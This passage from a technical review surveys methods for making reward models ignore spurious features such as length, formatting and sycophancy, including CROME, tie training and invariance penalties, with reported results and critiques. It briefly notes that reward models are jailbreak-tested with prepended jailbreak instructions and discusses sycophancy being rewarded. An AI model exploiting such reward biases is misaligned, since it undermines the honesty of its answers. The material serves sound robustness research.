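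It is also unclear why the unconditional penalty helped. Each review appears once with the right sentiment and once with the wrong one. A score that matches "food" with "positive" therefore has the same distribution for reviews that mention food and those that don't, so the unconditional penalty on the score would be zero. The improvement may have come from applying the penalty to the internal representation.

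In the last experiment, on discrimination, Wang and colleagues selected 35,567 conversations that mentioned demographic terms and sorted them into 60 bins by age, gender and race. They then tested the policies on yes-or-no decisions about people, such as who should have priority for a kidney transplant. Some questions stated race and gender, and others implied them through a name. The average effect of demographic attributes on the decisions was 0.121 with the plain reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional penalty.

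Most of this improvement came from age in the questions that used names, where the unconditional penalty reduced the effect from 0.261 to 0.036. The effect of race in the same questions fell only from 0.230 to 0.213, and the conditional penalty raised the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264. Veitch and colleagues note that in fairness research the marginal condition corresponds to demographic parity and the conditional one to equalized odds. These standards compete, so choosing between the two penalties is partly a choice about what fair treatment means.

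### Invariance across environments

An MMD penalty requires a measurement of the feature. Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead requires several environments, which are data sets where the spurious correlations differ in strength. It looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input on which a single predictor $w$ is the best choice in every environment $e$:

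$$w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_e(w' \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } e$$

$R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. Neutral answers tended to win in one of the human preference collections described earlier and lose in another. A predictor that rewards neutrality can't be the best one in both, so the method would discard that feature even if no one had identified it. But if every group of raters enjoys flattery equally, nothing in the method would remove flattery.

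A spurious combination of features can also go undetected when there are too few environments. Suppose that length equals $u$ plus noise in environment A and $0.5u$ plus noise in environment B, while the number of bullet points equals $0.5u$ plus noise in A and $u$ plus noise in B. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution in both environments, the sum of the two features is $1.5u$ plus noise with the same distribution in each. The sum predicts utility equally well in A and B and passes the test, although a policy could raise it without improving its answers. If a third environment were added where both features equal $u$ plus noise, the sum there would be $2u$ plus noise, so it would no longer be invariant.

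In general, a combination of $d$ such features must satisfy one equation for each environment after the first. With $E$ environments, some combination passes whenever $E \le d$. Text has so many surface features that a handful of preference data sets can't rule out all such combinations.

Veitch and colleagues contrast this with counterfactual invariance, which concerns individual responses and can be pursued with data from a single environment. They add that their guarantees cover cases where the label influences the text, which Arjovsky and colleagues' framework excludes. However, their approach requires someone to name and measure the feature.

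### Separating causal and non-causal factors

Yang and colleagues try to avoid naming features by dividing the network's representation in two. In their method, CausalRM, an encoder converts the representation $h$ of a response into a causal part $z^c$ and a non-causal part $z^{nc}$, and only $z^c$ goes into the score. A decoder reconstructs $h$ from both parts together, which prevents the encoder from discarding information. A second scoring network, the adversary, is trained to predict the human choice from $z^{nc}$. Gradient reversal changes the sign of the adversary's learning signal before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to make the adversary's predictions worse.

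The encoder minimises the sum

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}^{c}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}^{nc}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} - \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

The first term is the usual preference loss, computed from $z^c$. The two KL terms limit how much information each part carries, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction error, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's loss.

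This objective separates information that predicts human choices from information that doesn't, which differs from separating core from spurious information. If length helps predict choices, the adversary pushes it out of $z^{nc}$ and the preference loss pulls it into $z^c$. In the careful-author example, the most compact $z^c$ would be the single number $0.444c + 0.111s$, which is the score that rewards length. The method should be better at removing details that carry no information about the label.

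The experimental results were more favorable than this reasoning suggests. Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with a standard reward model, GoalRM, which learns representations by contrasting preferred and rejected responses, and InfoRM, which limits information without dividing it. They trained all four on dialogue data in which "Sure, here is the response:" preceded 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses. In the test data, the phrase preceded 30% of both chosen and rejected responses. The table shows how each model changed relative to the same kind of model trained on unaltered data.

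| Reward model | Accuracy, same kind of dialogue | Change (points) | Accuracy, other dialogue data sets | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2% | −11.4 | 53.9% | −5.8 |
| GoalRM | 62.2% | −8.9 | 56.9% | −3.8 |
| InfoRM | 66.8% | −4.0 | 57.3% | −2.5 |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | −1.7 | 61.2% | −1.1 |

If the phrase appeared independently in the two responses of each test pair, a CausalRM model that always preferred the response with the phrase when only one had it would have lost about nine points. The actual loss was 1.7 points, which implies that the model relied on the phrase much less. The objective doesn't explain this, because the phrase strongly predicted the training labels. The phrase also signals compliance with a request rather than agreement with an opinion, so the test provides little evidence about sycophancy, although Yang and colleagues use that term for it.

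On unaltered data, CausalRM's average accuracy was 1.2 to 2.6 points higher than the best alternative's across mathematics and dialogue. A policy trained with CausalRM gave the right final answer to 74.0% of mathematical problems similar to the training set, compared with 67.8% with the standard reward model and 72.5% with GoalRM. CausalRM's average score also varied little across groups of responses of different lengths, with a standard deviation of 0.03. That comparison is correlational, and it can favor a model whose scores vary little overall.

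### Penalising several shortcuts together

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, aim to remove several named features with one penalty. They treat a shortcut as a set of transformations of a response, such as making it longer or changing its tone. In theory, anyone could make a comparison of two responses invariant by averaging over all transformed versions of both:

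$$\mathcal{K}(y_w, y_l) = \int\!\!\int \kappa(g y_w, g' y_l)\, d\mu(g)\, d\mu(g')$$

Here $\kappa$ measures similarity, $g$ and $g'$ are transformations, and $\mu$ weights them evenly. The theory requires the transformations to form a group, so each must have an exact inverse within the set. Shortening an answer has no exact inverse, because lengthening it can't recover the deleted words.

Nobody can compute this average for text, so the practical method measures a list of features $\Phi_j$ instead. Ye and colleagues count characters, calculate the share of distinct words, and have GPT-4o rate qualities such as sycophancy. They then compute how alike the two responses are in these features:

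$$\mathcal{K}_{\text{inv}} = \sum_j \alpha_j\, e^{-\|\Phi_j(y_w) - \Phi_j(y_l)\|^2/\omega_j^2}$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1, and $\omega_j$ sets the scale of each feature. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l) - \lambda_1 \mathcal{K}_{\text{inv}}\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2$$

averaged over the pairs, with the correlations computed within each batch. The first change demands a slightly larger margin when the two responses are alike in their surface features, so such pairs count for more in training. But $\mathcal{K}_{\text{inv}}$ doesn't depend on which response is longer, so it can't subtract a preference for length, and $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1. At that value, it increases a pair's influence by at most about 10%. The correlation term probably does most of the work, and it is a weaker form of the unconditional condition, with the same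 bias against useful length. The GPT-4o ratings also include creativity and helpfulness, which are core criteria for many prompts, and Ye and colleagues don't justify treating them as shortcuts.

Ye and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for a plain Bradley–Terry model from the project that supplied their training data. On RM-Bench, it scored 71.0%, slightly above the best competitor's 70.1%. They also report that the scores it gave responses on RM-Bench had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy.

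On the same benchmark, the model was right on 90.6% of the easy pairs, where the better answer is the more elaborate one, but only 46.9% of the hard pairs, where the better answer is the plainer one. This gap of 43.7 points is slightly larger than the best competitor's, at 42.4. The correlation can be near zero despite this gap because it pools responses to all prompts, while accuracy depends on comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

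### Recovering factors that do not vary with the feature

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove conditions under which a representation free of a named feature can be learned from data. They assume that hidden factors generate each text and that the text determines all of them. A measured variable $S$, such as the presence of a phrase, stands in for the spurious criterion. Factors that vary with $S$ are called spurious ($Z_S$), and factors independent of $S$ are called bias-free ($Z_C$).

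Their first theorem shows that a model of the same form, fitted to unlimited data, recovers $Z_C$ up to a reversible change of coordinates. Two values of $S$ are enough, provided the probability of every event that depends on the spurious factors varies with $S$. In practice, Ng and colleagues train an encoder and a decoder to reconstruct the text, adding a penalty on any dependence between the estimated $Z_C$ and $S$. They then freeze the encoder and train a small reward model on $Z_C$ alone.

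The guarantee applies to factors that are independent of the feature, so it has the same limitation as the unconditional penalty. If careful authors write longer answers, care varies with length and so counts as spurious. In the numerical example, the recovered factor would again be $c - 0.2s$. Padding an answer changes this factor, although Ng and colleagues describe their representation as counterfactually invariant.

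Their experiments with small BERT-based reward models also independently test the MMD penalty. They varied how often the planted phrase or topic accompanied the correct answer in the test data and recorded each method's lowest accuracy.

| Reward model | Lowest accuracy, planted phrase | Lowest accuracy, topic bias |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 47% | 31% |
| MMD penalty | 54% | 34% |
| Method of Ng and colleagues | 63% | 60% |
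| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

On topic bias, the MMD penalty improved the plain model by only three points and left it well below random scoring. The new method did much better, but only part of the gain came from separating the factors. When Ng and colleagues trained a reward model on all of the encoder's factors, including the spurious ones, its lowest accuracy was 55%. With the spurious factors alone, it was 53%. Separating the factors had a clearer effect on measured topic bias, which was 0.42 with all the factors and 0.15 with $Z_C$ alone.

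A second theorem uses differences between raters instead of a measured feature. If each rater's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors, and the weights vary enough between raters, the factors that all raters share can be identified. These shared factors are the same as the bias-free factors only if every rater responds to every bias-free factor and no spurious factor influences everyone. The method would therefore discard a core criterion that one rater ignores and keep flattery if every rater enjoys it. Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a measured feature, so it is unknown whether real groups of raters differ enough for the second approach to work.

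## Training on counterfactual pairs, ties and stated reasons

Invariance penalties are meant to compensate statistically for the lack of answers that differ in only one feature. Developers can instead change the data, for example by adding answers edited in one respect, adding ties, or asking raters for their reasons. Some of these remedies don't require anyone to name the spurious criterion, but each needs other information that people or language models can get wrong.

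### One prompt through CROME

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, present CROME, which edits only core criteria and never touches spurious ones directly. They start from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 preference pairs, and use the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash as an "oracle" that decides what matters for each prompt. One prompt asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The rejected answer names greenhouse gases and changes in land use. CROME then proceeds in five steps:

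1. The oracle reads the prompt and the answers and lists five causal attributes, which here include accuracy and conciseness.
2. It rewrites the rejected answer to improve one attribute at a time. The version with better accuracy adds that the gases trap heat and that darker surfaces absorb more radiation. Each improved version becomes the winner of a pair with the original.
3. It also makes the chosen answer worse along one attribute at a time, and each degraded version becomes the loser of a pair.
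4. CROME places pairs of answers, original or rewritten, under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. In one published example, two answers about the themes of a Renaissance comedy appear under a question about the serial-port standards RS232 and RS485.
5. A reward model trained on the original pairs predicts each new label. CROME keeps a pair only if the predicted probability is more than 0.2 away from the target, which is one half for a tie.

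The procedure generates about 20 new pairs for each original one, and filtering leaves a training set about 3.5 times the size of UltraFeedback. Ordinary pairs use the usual preference loss. For a tie whose two scores differ by $\Delta$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. (The paper prints this term with the opposite sign, but its description makes the intention clear.)

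### The mismatched question

Improving the accuracy of the global-warming answer also made it longer, so a reward model trained on such pairs alone could still learn to reward length. As answers to the serial-port question, both versions are equally useless, but they still differ in length, vocabulary and layout. The tie loss increases if any of these differences affects the score, so nobody has to identify which feature is responsible.

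A simple model shows the mechanism. Let $c$ be a core feature, $s$ a spurious one, and let $g$ equal 1 if the answer addresses the question and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the reward model's score is

$$r = g\,\theta_c c + \theta_s s$$

When two answers are scored under an unrelated question, their scores differ by $\theta_s \Delta s$. The tie loss therefore pushes $\theta_s$ towards zero and does not affect $\theta_c$.

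But a network could also learn $r = g(\theta_c c + \theta_s s)$, which rewards the spurious feature only in relevant answers. This score satisfies every mismatched tie, however large $\theta_s$ is. Srivastava and colleagues say their ties teach a model to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant, which is almost exactly this outcome. Such a model would still prefer a bulleted answer to an equally good one in plain prose. Whether training removes the preference altogether depends on how the network generalises from irrelevant answers to relevant ones.

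Sycophancy is harder to train against with mismatched ties, because whether an answer agrees with the user depends on the prompt. An answer that endorses a user's opinion about a quarrel no longer agrees with anything when it is paired with a question about serial ports. These ties can discourage stock phrases such as "Yes, you are right", but they provide little direct training against agreement itself.

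An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) includes a theorem about the edited pairs. The theorem assumes yes-or-no attributes, perfect edits, and a true reward that depends on a few causal attributes and their products. With $m$ edited examples, $k$ causal attributes and $\ell$ spurious ones, the error in the estimated reward depends on $\ell$ only through a term proportional to $\sqrt{\log(k+\ell)/m}$, so even a very large number of spurious attributes increases the error only slightly. The theorem also assumes that editing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. The longer global-warming answer violates this assumption, and CROME needs ties because of such side effects.

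### Results for CROME

The table gives accuracies reported in the 2026 version for evaluators built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. A pairwise evaluator reads both answers together and picks one, while a Bradley–Terry reward model scores each separately. RRM is an earlier method that adds answers taken from other prompts. The benchmark reWordBench alters RewardBench's examples in ways that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing or adding stray punctuation. Srivastava and colleagues had to reconstruct reWordBench because it had not been released.

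| Evaluator and test | Plain training | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, RewardBench | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Pairwise, reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| Pairwise, held-out UltraFeedback | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, RewardBench | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, reWordBench | 61.5% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Bradley–Terry, held-out UltraFeedback | 74.6% | 74.8% | 74.0% |

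CROME does slightly worse on new pairs from UltraFeedback, its training source, and better elsewhere, as one would expect if it no longer used features that predict UltraFeedback's labels without making answers better. CROME's advantage over RRM on RewardBench is much smaller for reward models that output a single score.

The 2025 version of the paper reports headline gains over RRM of up to 5.4 points on RewardBench, 13.2 on its safety questions and 7.2 on reasoning. The 2026 version reports 5.3, 12.4 and 7.1, averaged over three training runs. The 2025 figures match another set of results in the 2026 appendix that seems to come from a single run.

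The 2026 version also breaks down the reWordBench results by type of alteration. CROME's average gain over RRM was 9.1 points, and its median gain was 5.6. Three of the 23 alterations, all of which put a known jailbreak instruction before a safety question, account for about 5.6 points of the average. When the alteration appended the losing piece of code to the winning one and vice versa, CROME did 31.1 points worse than RRM.

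The 2026 version also tests length bias on 761 RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer is at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. CROME was right on 83.2% of them, compared with 67.7% for RRM and 63.5% for plain training. An evaluator biased towards short answers would do well on these pairs, so a fair test also needs pairs in which the correct answer is longer.

The ablations support the ties less than Srivastava and colleagues suggest. Besides ties that use mismatched questions, they tried ties between an answer and its paraphrase, and "aligned" ties, in which the oracle rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's causal attributes but keeps the rejected answer's style. The table shows accuracy relative to RRM, in percentage points, from the 2026 version. Chat-Hard is a part of RewardBench with deliberately difficult questions.

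| Pairs added to the training data | RewardBench | Chat-Hard | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved and degraded answers only | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| The same, with mismatched-question ties | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
| The same, with paraphrase ties | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| The same, with aligned ties | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
| The same, with mismatched and aligned ties | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

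On RewardBench, only the two mixtures with mismatched questions improved on the edited pairs alone, although Srivastava and colleagues write that every kind of tie did. Nearly all of the improvement came from Chat-Hard. On reWordBench, which was designed to test robustness, mismatched ties alone did slightly worse than no ties. The edited pairs therefore account for most of CROME's gain over RRM, and aligned ties, which stay on topic, seem to improve robustness more than mismatched ones.

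Policies also improved, but by less. In the 2026 version, a policy trained with CROME's preferences won 59.9% of comparisons on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 after correction for length, compared with 56.2% for RRM. Without the correction, RRM's policy won slightly more often (79.6% against 78.5%). CROME's policy wrote answers less than 4% shorter than those of the policy from plain training. In best-of-N selection on harmful prompts, CROME limited the rise in successful attacks as the number of responses grew, but did not prevent it. Choosing among 32 responses instead of 2 raised the rate of successful attacks from 32.2% to 39.4% with CROME, and from 32.8% to 42.1% with plain training.

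### The oracle's judgment

CROME doesn't require knowing the spurious criteria in advance, but it relies on a language model, the oracle, to list the core ones. When Srivastava and colleagues used the weaker Gemma 3 27B as the oracle, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.2% on RewardBench and from 73.1% to 67.9% on reWordBench, though both results still beat RRM. Accuracy also dropped markedly when they replaced the oracle's lists with five fixed attributes that are usually spurious, including emoji, length and formatting.

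The CROME paper argues that its evaluator does more than copy the oracle, Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the 2026 results, the trained evaluator reached 87.9% on RewardBench, while Gemini reached 85.0% when it judged the answers directly. But Gemini had no rubric in this comparison. A fairer one would let it judge with the attributes it had listed. A higher average score also doesn't rule out shared blind spots. If the oracle considers reassurance a causal attribute of medical answers, CROME will generate pairs that reward reassurance.

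### Ties with random labels

Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which needs no special loss. Developers add pairs of responses with equal utility but different spurious features, and pick each winner at random. Their analysis attributes spurious weight to mean bias and leakage, and random labels prevent a tie from adding either. Suppose two answers are equally careful but differ in length by $\delta$. The difference between the chosen and the rejected answer in (care, length) is then $(0, \delta)$ half the time and $(0, -\delta)$ the other half, so

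$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi] = (0, 0), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top] = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \delta^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The zero mean shows that a tie favors neither long nor short answers on average. The single entry $\delta^2$ adds curvature to the loss in the direction of the spurious weight, which makes any weight on length costly, whether positive or negative. If a share $\alpha$ of the training pairs are ordinary and length is unrelated to care, the linear approximation multiplies the weight on length by

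$$\frac{\alpha\,\Sigma_{ss}}{\alpha\,\Sigma_{ss} + (1-\alpha)\,\delta^2}$$

where $\Sigma_{ss}$ is the mean squared length difference in ordinary pairs. With 25% ties and $\delta^2 = 5\,\Sigma_{ss}$, the factor is 0.375. In the earlier two-feature example, where training put a weight of 0.06 on care and 0.04 on length, these ties would lower the weight on length to 0.015 and leave the weight on care unchanged.

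Random labels on ties can change a weight even though they cancel on average, because the loss has a larger gradient when a label contradicts the model's prediction. If the model scores the longer answer two points higher, a label favoring the shorter answer pushes the gap down with a gradient of 0.88. A label favoring the longer answer pushes it up with a gradient of only 0.12, because the model already assigned that result a high probability. When the gap reaches zero, the two gradients balance and the ties have no further effect on average. Pairs in which the better answer is always the shorter one keep pushing the gap down past zero, so too many of them would teach the model to penalize length.

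A tie acts directly only on spurious weights, but the core weights may adjust in response. In the earlier example, careful answers tended to be long, but chosen answers were not longer than rejected ones on average. Training gave care a weight of 0.08 and length a weight of −0.04, and the same ties would change these to 0.066 and −0.012. When the ordinary labels depend only on care, the correct weights are 0.06 and 0, and the ties don't change them.

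### Experiments with tie training

In simulations with linear models, spurious weights shrank by the predicted factor. With the small neural network described earlier, making 25% of the pairs ties raised accuracy under reversed correlations from about 25% to about 70%. The network still relied substantially on the spurious features, since its accuracy was about 45 points higher on pairs where they agreed with quality than on pairs where they conflicted with it, down from about 70 points without ties. Ties made little difference in small training sets, where estimation error dominated.

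For the hotel recommendations, Moya and colleagues built ties from hotels with nearly equal utility and the greatest possible contrast in irrelevant details.

| Relation between irrelevant details and utility | Ordinary pairs only | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92.25% | 92.40% |
| No relation | 74.00% | 82.85% |
| Reversed | 64.20% | 86.70% |

The ties added training data, which might have helped by itself. But a control trained on ties that differed little in their irrelevant details reached only 77% under reversal, so those differences mattered.

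Oddly, the model did better with reversed details than with unrelated ones. If it had learned to ignore the details, the two accuracies should be about equal, but they differ by nearly four points, which is more than sampling error would explain with 2,000 pairs in each test. Perhaps the reversed test was easier in some other way, or training on ties overcorrected and left the model with a slight preference for hotels with worse details.

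### Equal utility and equal evidence

Two responses tie when they have equal utility, but the theory also requires their core features to be equal as the model represents them. These requirements differ when evidence about quality is noisy. In the earlier example of careful authors, the evaluator gives its noisy evidence about content, $c$, four times the weight it gives length, $s$.

Suppose a developer collects natural pairs with exactly equal utility and labels them at random. The two answers in a pair still differ in $c$, because $c$ is noisy. In the linear approximation, training on these ties shrinks both weights by the same proportion, so the ratio stays at four to one however many ties the developer adds. Pairs that annotators mark as equally good are the cheapest source of ties, but they would not correct this kind of reliance. They could still help if the model had given length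 weight because raters enjoy long answers.

Padded copies of the same answer work better because they leave the evidence about content unchanged. If a quarter of the pairs are such copies, and their mean squared difference in length is five times that of ordinary pairs, the ratio rises to about 12 to one. The score then explains 53.2% of the variance in utility on ordinary answers, down from 55.6%. Adding more padded copies moves the score towards $c$, whereas an unconditional invariance penalty would make the score penalise useful words.

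### Choosing which ties to use

A tie does nothing if the model already gives both responses the same score. In their October 2026 follow-up on selective tie learning, Moya and colleagues therefore estimate how much each tie would reduce spurious energy $E$, the measure of reliance introduced earlier. They first train a model on the $N$ ordinary pairs. If $d_j$ is the spurious difference between the two responses in tie $j$ and $m_j$ is the model's score difference, or margin, the tie's influence is

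$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{m_j}{2}\right)\big\langle \nabla_s E,\; K_s^{-1} d_j \big\rangle$$

The $\tanh$ factor measures how strongly the tie pushes on the weights, and it is zero when the margin is zero. The term in angle brackets measures whether that push is in a useful direction. Here $\nabla_s E$ is the direction in which spurious energy rises fastest, and $K_s$ is the curvature of the preference loss after the core weights have adjusted. Some ties have negative influence. For example, if the longer answer in a tie has fewer bullet points, training may lower the weight on length but raise the weight on bullet points, which can increase overall reliance on spurious features.

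Computing influence requires gradients, curvature and a measure of spurious reliance. A rule that takes less computation is to choose the ties with the largest absolute margins. Under the paper's assumptions, a tie's expected influence is proportional to $m_j \tanh(m_j/2)$, so a tie with a margin of 2 has about 12 times the expected influence of one with a margin of 0.5. These assumptions are a log-linear policy, identical core features within each tie, and normally distributed spurious differences that vary in the same pattern as those in the ordinary pairs. The proof also covers only small changes to the training data, although the experiments use ties at full weight.

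The table compares selection by margin with random selection when the spurious correlations are reversed. In the emoji task, the safer of two responses is always the preferred one. It usually has more emojis than the other response in training, but fewer in the test.

| Setting | Ties selected by margin | Random ties they matched or beat |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear model | 100 | About 300 |
| Small neural network | 500 | 1,500 |
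| Llama 1B, hotels | 300 | 750 |
| Llama 1B, emojis | 500 | 750 |

With 500 ties each, selection by margin reached 92.1% on hotels and 68.4% on emojis, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% for random selection. It did about as well as influence estimates, which take more computation, and better on emojis. The advantage over random selection shrinks as the number of selected ties approaches the size of the pool. CROME's filter is a rough version of the same idea. It keeps only ties for which the first model gives one answer more than a 70% chance of winning, or a margin above about 0.85.

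The experimenters knew which features were spurious and built the ties by changing only those. If the ties were less reliable, selecting them by margin could cause harm, because a large margin may also mean that one response really is better. Suppose spurious differences contribute a variance of 1 to the margin, and real quality differences that the developer overlooked contribute an independent 0.25. Among pairs with a margin of 3, the overlooked part has a mean square of 0.56, more than twice its average across all pairs. Selecting by margin would therefore pick the worst cases of pairs wrongly certified as ties, along with the most useful ties.

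### Certifying that two answers are equally good

Moya and colleagues argue that approximate ties are good enough, which is plausible when the remaining differences in utility are small and unrelated to the spurious features. They also acknowledge that constructing ties systematically at scale is an open problem. A critic of tie training makes the more serious objection that, if nobody can observe utility, a developer has to certify ties with a better proxy than the one behind the ordinary labels, such as a slow expert review instead of a quick impression. The two proxies are likely to have correlated errors, because whatever misleads a careful reviewer will usually mislead a hurried one too.

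Suppose hurried raters reward both padding and fabricated citations in answers about ibuprofen, and an expert reviewer notices padding but doesn't check citations. Training on the expert's ties will reduce the weight the evaluator gives to padding. But the expert may also declare a tie between an answer with a real warning about kidney damage and one that replaces the warning with an impressive fake citation. Training on that tie pushes the evaluator to score the citation as highly as the warning. If the ordinary labels had come from someone who did check citations, these ties would make the evaluator worse.

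According to the paper that introduced tie training, the method cannot take an evaluator beyond the best available judgment of quality, but it still reduces reliance on features that mislead only weaker judgment. Apparent success is the most worrying case, because the most helpful ties would pair actions that are equally good but not equally impressive, and a judge swayed by appearances can't identify them reliably.

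Mismatched questions largely avoid this problem, because even a non-expert can see that two essays on global warming are equally useless to someone asking about serial ports. But these ties provide evidence about irrelevant answers, and developers mostly need evaluators to compare relevant ones. Ties between relevant answers give more direct evidence but are harder to certify.

### Stated reasons

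ReCouPLe (Hwang and colleagues, March 2026) uses a rater's stated reason to separate the features that caused a choice from those that merely accompanied it. In the paper's example, a robot chooses a box for toys, and the labels alone cannot show whether the rater preferred the large red box for its size or its colour. If the rater adds that the toys fit inside, ReCouPLe can attribute the preference to size.

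A rater's stated reason can provide information missing from the labels, without requiring an edited copy or a tie. Its value depends on whether raters know why they chose an answer and describe the reason precisely. Someone who picks an answer because it is flattering may sincerely call it "more helpful". "More thorough" could refer to a warning about kidney damage or to three paragraphs of repetition. Developers can check a stated reason by changing only the feature it names and asking the rater to choose again, although this again requires clean edits.

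### Reweighting the existing pairs

*Patterning in Practice* (Moya et al., September 2026) describes patterning, which uses susceptibilities to reweight existing preference pairs in training so that a reward model's behavior changes in a desired way. A susceptibility is a first-order estimate of how a measured behavior would respond to a small change in the data, and is similar to the influence of a tie.

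For length bias, a developer might measure how much the score rises when someone pads an answer, and give more weight to the training pairs that reduce this rise. These would often be pairs in which a short, careful answer beat a long, careless one. Reweighting needs no new labels, but it can't teach the model to distinguish features that always occur together in the data. If only a few pairs contain one feature without the other, weighting them heavily also magnifies any errors in their labels.

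### What each method asks of a developer

| Method | What the developer must supply | Must someone name the spurious criterion? | A likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROME | A language model trusted to list and edit core criteria | No | The oracle's mistakes become labels |
| Tie training | Pairs of equal utility that differ in spurious features | No, if the ties are varied enough | Ties inherit the certifier's blind spots |
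| Selective tie learning | A pool of reliable ties and a model trained on ordinary pairs | Not when selecting by margin | The largest margins expose false ties to selection |
| ReCouPLe | Raters' reasons for their choices | No, but raters must name what mattered | Reasons are vague or mistaken |
| Patterning | A measurement of the unwanted behavior | Yes, at least as a behavior to measure | Reliance moves to something unmeasured |

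Srivastava and colleagues estimate that generating 600,000 responses for CROME cost about $120, compared with about $300 of computing time to train one reward model with RRM. Even with 50% more data, RRM still scored below CROME on RewardBench, at 82.6%. Expert time is much harder to buy at that scale. A physician who certifies that two answers about ibuprofen are equally safe has to check every claim in both, including those a language model would accept because they sound right.
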